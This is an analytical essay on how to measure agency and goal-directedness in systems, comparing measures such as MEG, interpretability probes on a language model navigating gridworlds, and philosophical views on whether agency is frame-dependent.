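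These examples show that agreement doesn't guarantee truth, but few defenders of robustness think it does. The trick plate is a shared fault, and the calculation above allows for one. Hudson has a more interesting objection to arguments that assume results are independent once the truth is known. Under that assumption, a scientist could repeat one experiment with trivial changes and push the probability of a claim up to its limit, so diversity among experiments would hardly matter. That would be absurd, but near-identical experiments share nearly all their possible faults. Once the calculation includes those faults, repeating the experiment quickly stops raising the probability.

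Another of his examples, an invented animal kind made up of all horses and dogs, is harder to dismiss. Genetic tests, physical appearance and expert opinion will all agree on which animals belong to it, but that doesn't make it a natural kind. Agency measures might similarly agree on which systems to call agents without showing that these systems have anything important in common.

Hudson recommends using different methods to find out different things. We identify an apple by its sweet taste, whitish flesh and crunchy texture, and learn more from checking all three than from confirming the taste three times. For a suspected agent, one method could test whether a goal predicts its moves, another whether it adapts when the effects of its actions change, and a third whether it stores information about where the goal is.

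### How independent the agency measures are

The agent-or-device test and MEG use different formulas, but both score a goal hypothesis by how well it predicts the system's actions, and both rely on the same account of how a system pursues goals. An analyst who uses both will usually give them the same variables and candidate goals.

The two measures therefore tend to make the same mistakes. If the analyst adds enough specially fitted loops to the list of goals, both can describe a circling triangle as pursuing one of them. If both allow only one fixed goal, both will poorly predict a system that changes its goal halfway. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results, but stronger than a single result because they compare the goal hypothesis with different alternatives. Analysts could estimate how often the two err together by running both on a large set of controls and calculating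 the S values in Dethier's formula.

Agreement between the method of Kenton and colleagues and either of the other two is stronger evidence, because their method tests for adaptation after an intervention instead of predictable actions. A replay program would fail this test. However, the method also depends on the analyst's choice of variables, so an omitted variable could make all three give wrong results.

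### Behaviour and internals of a language model

A probe of a network's activations and a score for its moves can go wrong in different ways, so evidence from inside a system might seem more independent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines both kinds of evidence for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The researchers gave the model a text map of a grid with walls and a goal square, and asked it for one move at a time. They used five grid sizes and six wall densities, with ten grids for each combination and ten runs on each grid.

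The model always chose a best move in open grids but did so only 66.6% of the time in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The researchers also tested whether the model would pursue something other than the goal. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games.

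Small classifiers called probes tried to identify the contents of each square from the model's activations just before it began to reason. On 11-by-11 grids, a non-linear probe identified 75.7% of squares correctly and a linear one 39.1%. Even on the largest grids, the average error in locating the goal or the model's own position was less than two squares.

The researchers then checked whether the model's mistakes made sense on the map they had decoded. On average, 82.5% of its moves were best moves on that map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

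These percentages should be compared with chance. In open space, a goal that lies diagonally makes two of the four moves equally good, so a random move would often be a best move on an unrelated map. In mazes, usually only one move is best, so chance is about 25%, and the decoded map explained 37.4% of the mistakes. The decoded map also predicted the model's moves slightly less well than the true grid, on which about 87% of them were best moves. The researchers got better results by considering several possible positions for the model and the goal. But if a move counts as correct when it suits any of these positions, adding more positions can raise the score but never lower it.

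Another probe was used to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. After the model had reasoned, the best probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% for random guessing. Before reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. A stricter baseline would be to predict that the model keeps moving in the same direction.

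This plan probe adds little independent evidence of a goal, because the researchers trained it on the moves that the model went on to make. The same kind of probe, trained on a program that follows walls or wanders by habit, might predict that program's moves too. The probe's success shows that the activations contain information about upcoming moves, whether or not those moves serve a goal.

The map probe is more independent, because the researchers trained it on the true grid, not on the model's moves. But the grid was in the prompt, and a model might store its layout for any task. A useful control would be to give the model the same grids and ask it to count the walls. If the probe could locate the goal square just as well during that task, the stored location would be weak evidence that the model was pursuing the square.

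The researchers also tried to change the model's moves by replacing its activations with those from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. This worked only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had decoded the map had no effect. The probes may therefore have found information that the model doesn't use at those positions.

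Evidence from behaviour and evidence from internals still rule out different alternative explanations. A program could reach the goal by replaying recorded moves without storing a map, and a model could store a map without going anywhere. A system that both stores a map and reaches the goal is harder to explain without attributing a goal to it. But the two kinds of evidence are only partly independent, because they came from the same model and task, and the experimenters chose the goal square used for both.

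### Separating ability from goal-directedness

A model that fails in a maze may be unable to navigate it or may not be using the ability it has. In either case, its success rate and the share of its moves that are optimal fall, and MEG for the intended goal usually falls too. Several measures can therefore all indicate that a system is barely goal-directed when it only lacks ability.

Everitt and colleagues designed their measure to separate the two. They estimate a language model's capability from its performance on subtasks, such as measuring a single block, rather than on the full tower-building task. The table applies their formula to three imaginary models, assuming that stacking random blocks gives an average height of 10 cm.

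| Model | Average tower | Best it could manage | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 cm | 14 cm | 1.0 |
| B | 14 cm | 18 cm | 0.5 |
| C | 17 cm | 20 cm | 0.7 |

Models A and B perform equally well, but A uses all of its ability and B uses only half. Model C builds the tallest towers but scores lower than A on goal-directedness. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation*, Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness in real language models was measurably distinct from performance and generalised across tasks.

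High scores from both this measure and MEG rule out more alternative explanations than high scores from two predictive measures would. This measure still depends on a good estimate of capability. If a model also performs below its ability on the subtasks, the estimate will be too low and the score too high. The measure also assumes that the analyst knows the goal. A model that builds a tower for stability rather than height could get a low score while pursuing that goal very effectively.

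### When measures disagree

Disagreement can be stronger evidence than unanimity. In the example with five measures, suppose four return "agent" and one doesn't. A fault that forces all five to return "agent" can't have occurred, so the factor is

(0.9⁴ × 0.1) / (0.2⁴ × 0.8) ≈ 51

This is far more than the 2.4 for five agreements. The contrast is smaller if the fault makes each measure return "agent" only 95% of the time, in which case four agreements give a factor of 4.4 and five give 2.8. With the original fault, three agreements give a factor of only 1.4.

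The measures may also capture different properties. The mouse that turns towards the smell by reflex gets the maximum score on MEG, while the agent-or-device test may favour classifying it as a device. Both results are correct, and averaging them would hide the difference between them, which is the most useful information about the mouse.

In other cases, one measure contains a bad assumption. Houkes and colleagues describe how disagreement between models can help researchers who study scientific communities. Several models had agreed on how communication between scientists affects their success, but one based on exchanges of arguments didn't reproduce the result. By comparing the models, the designers of the argument-based model identified the assumptions responsible for the difference and learned more about when the original result applies.

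An analyst can do the same with the triangle that changed balloons halfway, which the fixed-goal model classified as a device and the switching model classified as an agent. The two models differ mainly in whether an agent can change its goal, so the analyst could next watch the triangle in new layouts and check whether the switching model predicts its changes of direction better than a device model with a longer memory does.

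## Whether a robust verdict describes the system or the observer

Suppose an experimenter puts a magenta balloon in a different place in each of 50 gridworld layouts, and the triangle takes the shortest route to it every time, making 500 moves in all. For simplicity, suppose that only one move is best at each step. Analysts vary the prior odds, the devices' memory, the boundary and the list of goals, and they get the verdict "agent" in every frame they consider plausible.

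Somebody then proposes a contrived frame whose language for device rules has a very short name for "make exactly these 500 moves". This rule therefore gets half of the device weight, which gives the device mixture a likelihood of about 1/2. The agent mixture has four equally weighted goals and a likelihood of ¼ × 1/501, or about 1 in 2,000. With even prior odds, the posterior odds are about 1,000 to 1 for "device".

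The stable verdict might be a fact about the triangle, or only about how these analysts like to describe things. The main positions on this question treat the contrived frame quite differently.

### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* starts from four conditions for agency, taken largely from a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. The system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. An analyst has to make a separate commitment to check each condition, and the four commitments together form the frame.

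The first commitment is to a boundary between the system and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which can belong to the person holding it or to the surroundings, depending on the activity. Jiang's results show that a program's optimal policy can also change with the boundary.

The second is a set of causal variables. A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, while a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over is not the source of its fall. When Kenton and colleagues formalized this kind of distinction, the result depended on which variables the model included.

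The third is a principle for deciding what counts as a goal. A reward function that gives zero for everything fits any behaviour, just as constant utilities fitted the stone. Analysts can exclude it by preferring simple goals, or by asking whether a goal helps them predict anything, but they can't determine from the behaviour which principle to use.

Whether a program adapts depends on the standard for adaptation. A program that always responds to the same input in the same way adapts in the sense that its output varies with its input. It doesn't adapt by a stricter standard that requires its rule to change, because its rule is fixed.

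Since agency requires all four conditions, the paper concludes that agency is relative to a frame. The argument is purely philosophical, though the paper suggests that what is needed to define a frame formally already exists. It leaves open how to choose a frame.

This argument proves less than its conclusion suggests. For causal variables and adaptation, the paper claims only that two frames disagree about some or many systems. A particular system could still get the same verdict in every reasonable frame. Some of the commitments also determine which question is being asked, without making its answer depend on who asks it. "Does the output vary with the input?" and "Does the rule change?" are different questions, each with a definite answer. The paper acknowledges that the boundary might be such a case, since a different boundary may simply pick out a different system, but maintains that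 the other three conditions are enough for its argument.

On this view, "agent" and "device" are both correct descriptions of the triangle, each in its own frame. The paper calls the choice of commitments arbitrary, which leaves no reason to prefer the plausible frames, but it mentions greater predictive or explanatory power as a possible reason to prefer some frames over others.

### The fit between a model and a system

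Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a goal-directedness score measures how well a formal model fits a system rather than an objective property of the system. Their main argument concerns the granularity of goals. If a list of conditions describes a goal, an analyst needs a way to tell that goal from one with an extra condition. For example, a mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, now or later, and all of it or only the protein.

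Suppose every piece of cheese so far has had the same ten features, such as being yellow, fresh and made from cow's milk. A goal could require any combination of these features, so 2^10 = 1,024 goals fit the record equally well. Offering the system a piece that lacks one feature eliminates half of them. Ten such tests, one for each feature, would leave a single goal, but only among goals built from the features the experimenter thought of.

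A model can also fit badly for reasons other than a lack of goals. In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, two mice smell the same cheese. If one mouse moves away, it may be bluffing to mislead its rival, or it may have a poor sense of smell. A diagram with only one decision-maker can't represent the bluff, so a low score might reflect the rival's absence from the diagram.

However, an analyst can be unsure exactly which goal a mouse has without being unsure whether it has one. All 1,024 goals predict that the mouse will go to a piece of cheese with the usual features, so the analyst can be confident of that prediction without knowing which goal is correct. The fit depends on the mouse as well as the model. If the same model predicts one mouse well and another badly in the same environment, the mice must differ in some way.

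Rajcic and Søgaard ask researchers to state the assumptions behind the measures and use them only in suitable settings, rather than abandon them. They would presumably say that many goal models fit the triangle, and that the contrived device model does too. But the contrived model was bound to fit, because somebody copied its rule from the record.

### Looking inside the system

Kagan and colleagues object that frame-dependence would make agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". They look for agency in a system's internal dynamics instead. Their best argument is that a capacity can exist without showing in behaviour. The best poker player at a table may lose because of bad cards, but would probably have won with different ones. Similarly, a brain doesn't lose its capacity for agency when the body can't carry out an intended movement.

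*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) also argues for an internal account, because the intentional stance doesn't model how a system initiates an action. It proposes that an agent has laws of its own at a coarse-grained level, and that this level can affect the levels below it.

For the triangle, this approach means examining the program itself. A planner and a stored list of 500 moves have different contents, whatever language is used to score the moves. This is an advantage over any measure that uses only a record of behaviour.

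But an analyst who looks inside still has to choose how to describe what is there. Kagan and colleagues' classes depend on whether the analyst treats a changing quantity as a state or as part of the rule. Their poker example doesn't require looking inside, since dealing more hands would reveal the better player. Even if frame-dependence had the consequence they dislike, that wouldn't show it to be false. A property such as velocity can also be relative to a frame without being a matter of opinion.

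### Patterns that make prediction cheaper

Dennett takes a middle position, in which observers choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but the stance works only if the behaviour contains a suitable pattern. Dennett (1991) proposes in *Real Patterns* that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anybody finds that description.

He illustrates this with rectangles of 900 dots. The same program printed all of them as a row of alternating black and white squares, with different amounts of noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. One can instead state the pattern in a few bits and then list the exceptions. If noise flips each dot with probability p, the exceptions take about 900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) is the entropy in bits of a yes-or-no event with that probability.

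| Dots flipped | Bits for the exceptions | Bits saved, before stating the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

Two observers can find different real patterns in the same data. One might use a simple pattern that takes 20 bits to state and gets 25% of the dots wrong, and the other a more complicated pattern that takes 100 bits and gets 20% wrong. Including the bits needed to correct the errors, both descriptions come to about 750 bits. The observers will disagree about particular dots, yet both could make money by betting against someone who guesses. Dennett holds that there need be no further fact about which of them is right, and that the same can be true of two interpretations of a person's beliefs and desires.

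By this standard, the short name in the contrived frame saves no bits, because anyone who uses it also needs a dictionary that lists the 500 moves, which takes 1,000 bits at two bits per move. The goal hypothesis gives a shorter description if its planning routine and the name of a balloon together take fewer than 1,000 bits.

A new layout provides a simpler test. Suppose the triangle takes ten best moves to reach the balloon in a 51st layout. The contrived rule doesn't cover this layout, so it gives each of the four possible moves a probability of 1/4, and its likelihood falls by a factor of 4^10, or about a million. The likelihood of the agent mixture hardly changes. The odds go from 1,000 to 1 for "device" to about 1,000 to 1 for "agent". The inventor of the contrived frame can prevent this only by adding the new moves to the dictionary after seeing them.

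One objection is that saving computation matters only to observers with limited computing power. A being that could calculate the motion of every atom would not need to attribute goals. In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines Martians who can do this and argues that they could predict each event separately but would still miss what some events have in common. For example, people can order the same shares with many different finger movements and sounds, and the market responds the same way to all of them.

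Another objection is that compression admits too many patterns. *Real Patterns* compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which aren't physical parts of an object but are useful in calculations. Dennett contrasts centres of gravity with the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost. With enough information, everyone would agree on where that point is, but knowing its location wouldn't help anyone predict anything. A verdict about agency could be equally useless even if everyone agreed on it.

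*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter criterion based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program can compute the interpretation. The contrived frame would probably fail this test too, because a program that expands the frame's short name has to store all 500 moves.

### Detection in independent ways

Wimsatt (1981) argues in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* that we should regard something as real if we can detect it in many independent ways. For example, we find the edge of a table in the same place whether we look at it or touch it, and independent senses are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

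For the triangle, an analyst could combine the earlier tests of prediction, adaptation and stored information. If all three indicate the same goal, the contrived frame hardly matters, because Wimsatt's criterion doesn't require every possible method to agree. Wimsatt has since accepted that his view makes reality a matter of degree and that later evidence can overturn a conclusion.

Recomputing one measure on one record doesn't count as detecting a goal in several independent ways, however many frames the analyst tries. The philosopher Mahdi Khalili suggests a narrower criterion, which is to accept a property as real only if the independent evidence supports it and no other. The 500 moves alone don't meet this criterion, because a replay program could have produced them.

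### A conversion rule for agency

Velocity shows how a quantity can be relative without being arbitrary. If a passenger walks forwards at 5 km/h in a train that travels at 100 km/h, the passenger's velocity is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Everyone can convert between the two frames with one rule:

velocity relative to the ground = velocity relative to the train + 100 km/h

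Neither observer can choose the number, and if two measurements break the rule, at least one of them is wrong. Near the speed of light a different formula applies, but it is just as definite. The rule also leaves some facts the same in both frames, such as which of two passengers is walking forwards faster.

A similar rule for agency would calculate a system's score in one frame from its score in another and the relation between the two frames. This is easy for some changes of frame. MEG stays the same when the analyst rescales the utilities, and if one set of variables screens off the decisions from another set, MacDermott and colleagues' inequality gives a bound on the score.

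No general rule can convert MEG scores from one target to another. If the target is the mouse's own move, recorded as left or right, a coin-tossing mouse and a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time both score 0. If the target is the cheese, the coin-tossing mouse still scores 0, but the other scores 0.19. A rule given only the first score would have to convert 0 into both 0 and 0.19. Velocities can be converted between frames because changing the frame shifts every object's velocity by the same amount.

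Analysts can still convert between targets if they keep more than the score. With a full table of what the mouse does in each situation, anyone can compute MEG for either target. Publishing the policy or the raw record with the score therefore largely replaces a conversion rule.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) compares systems only when the analyst has made matching choices for each. The analyst chooses what counts as outside the system, which broad states to treat as objects, two time horizons, and a policy for maintaining the system. Given these choices, a system is an agent if it can stay within safe limits, its broad states are stable, and its actions can make a difference outside it. The paper denies that this is an "arbitrary observer effect", because the choices are part of specifying the level of description.

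Using the same choices for both systems makes a comparison fair, but different choices can still produce different rankings. The mouse that always goes left scores higher than the cheese-seeking mouse for one target and lower for another. By contrast, the faster of two passengers on a train is faster in both the train's frame and the ground's.

### Interpreting physical systems as reasoners

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) gives a condition for interpreting a machine that changes state in response to inputs as a reasoner. An interpretation treats each state as a belief, meaning a probability distribution over something the machine can't observe, and includes a model of how that hidden thing produces the inputs. The interpretation is consistent if the belief always changes as Bayes' rule requires, which an experimenter could in principle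 test by measuring how the machine changes state. But a machine can have several consistent interpretations, and its dynamics don't determine which one is correct.

In one of their examples, a machine keeps separate counts of two kinds of input, which we can call heads and tails. Both counts start at one. An observer can interpret the machine as estimating a coin's bias. After four heads and two tails, the counts are 5 and 3, so under this interpretation the machine's estimated probability of heads is 5/8, or 0.625.

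A second machine stores only the difference between the counts. An observer can interpret it as deciding between two coins, one that lands heads 75% of the time and one that lands heads 25%. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the first coin by three. A difference of 2 therefore gives odds of 9 to 1, and under this interpretation the probability that the next flip lands heads is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70.

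Subtracting the counts turns any state of the first machine into a state of the second, and the states keep corresponding in this way if both machines receive the same inputs. Virgo and colleagues point out that the two-coin interpretation therefore fits the first machine as well. Two observers can attribute different beliefs to the same machine, 0.625 and 0.70, and both can be consistent.

An observer who knows the first attribution can recover the counts, subtract them and calculate the second. The conversion doesn't work in reverse, because a difference of 2 could come from counts of 5 and 3 or of 105 and 103. The first interpretation gives a probability of 0.625 for the smaller counts and about 0.505 for the larger ones.

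*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) proves that if two systems run without inputs, and one is a coarser copy of the other that stays in step with it, an observer can interpret each state of the coarser system as a belief about the finer one. For example, a 12-hour clock is a coarser copy of the 24-hour day. When its hour hand points to three, an observer can interpret this as a belief that the time is 3 a.m. or 3 p.m.

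Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add goals. The observer chooses a set of good conditions, and the system is a good regulator if, from some starting points, it never leaves that set. The observer can then attribute beliefs to the system that update consistently and always imply that the goal is met. The observer must choose the system's boundary, its goal and how it achieves the goal, but these choices are not arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible belong to the system's dynamics.

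A system's dynamics limit which goals an observer can attribute to it. For example, if a thermostat keeps an undisturbed room alternating between 19° and 20°, an observer can attribute to it the goal of keeping the room between 19° and 20°, or between 15° and 25°, but not the goal of keeping the room at exactly 19°, because the room leaves that temperature within a minute.

The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state, so the belief the observer attributes to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues (2025) call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They don't yet have a measure of how trivial an interpretation is.

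*Formalising the intentional stance 1* shows that the limits are weak if the observer may also choose the environment that the system believes it is in. In this imagined environment, the goal event is a success signal that the system can't see. Every system is optimal for some such environment. Every deterministic system is also the only optimal one for some environment, because the observer can imagine one in which any action the system wouldn't take makes success impossible. Leike and Hutter found something similar for freely chosen priors.

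The paper calls this a kind of "no-go theorem", because being optimal for some goal can't distinguish agents from other systems. It presents this as a challenge to tests like that of Orseau and colleagues. Giving little weight to complicated goals can address the challenge, but then the test's verdict depends on the weights.

The same paper gives a rule for updating an attribution over time. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first move and entering room X, and otherwise fails and enters room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart. A second success in room X would require action A, and a first success in room Y would require action B. Only one success matters, so the best choice is B. An observer who applied Bayes' rule to the rooms alone would expect A. To predict B, the observer must update the attributed belief as if the system had not yet succeeded.

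This rule connects one observer's attributions at different times, but not those of different observers. The environments that fit a given system can be of very different kinds, with no simple transformation between them, whereas utility functions for the same preferences differ only in scale and zero point. The paper has no method for ranking these environments, though it suggests that limits on a system's memory and other resources might help.

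### Who decides which frames are plausible

Virgo and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the observer's role. The first is to study every possible boundary, goal and way of achieving it, but this brings back the contrived frames and the environments in which any deviation is fatal. The second is to score the choices numerically, but somebody has to choose the scoring rule, and a score based on description length depends on the language used. The third is to prioritize a biological goal such as self-maintenance, which suits an animal much better than it suits a program that plans routes to balloons.

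If the analysts decide by intuition which frames to accept, the stable verdict may reflect only their shared habits. They can rely less on intuition by requiring each frame to pass two tests. The frame's author must fix it before seeing the behaviour it will score, and the frame must predict new behaviour better than guessing. The contrived frame fails both tests. A device language with a general routine for finding shortest routes could pass both, even if most analysts at first found it strange.

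That second frame might classify the triangle as a device, but it would make almost the same predictions as the goal hypothesis. Both would predict that the triangle will take a new route when the balloon moves. This prediction describes the triangle, and an experimenter can check it without deciding whether to call the triangle an agent. Whether a planning routine with a target counts as an agent or a device depends on how the analyst defines those words, so observing the triangle further can't settle it.
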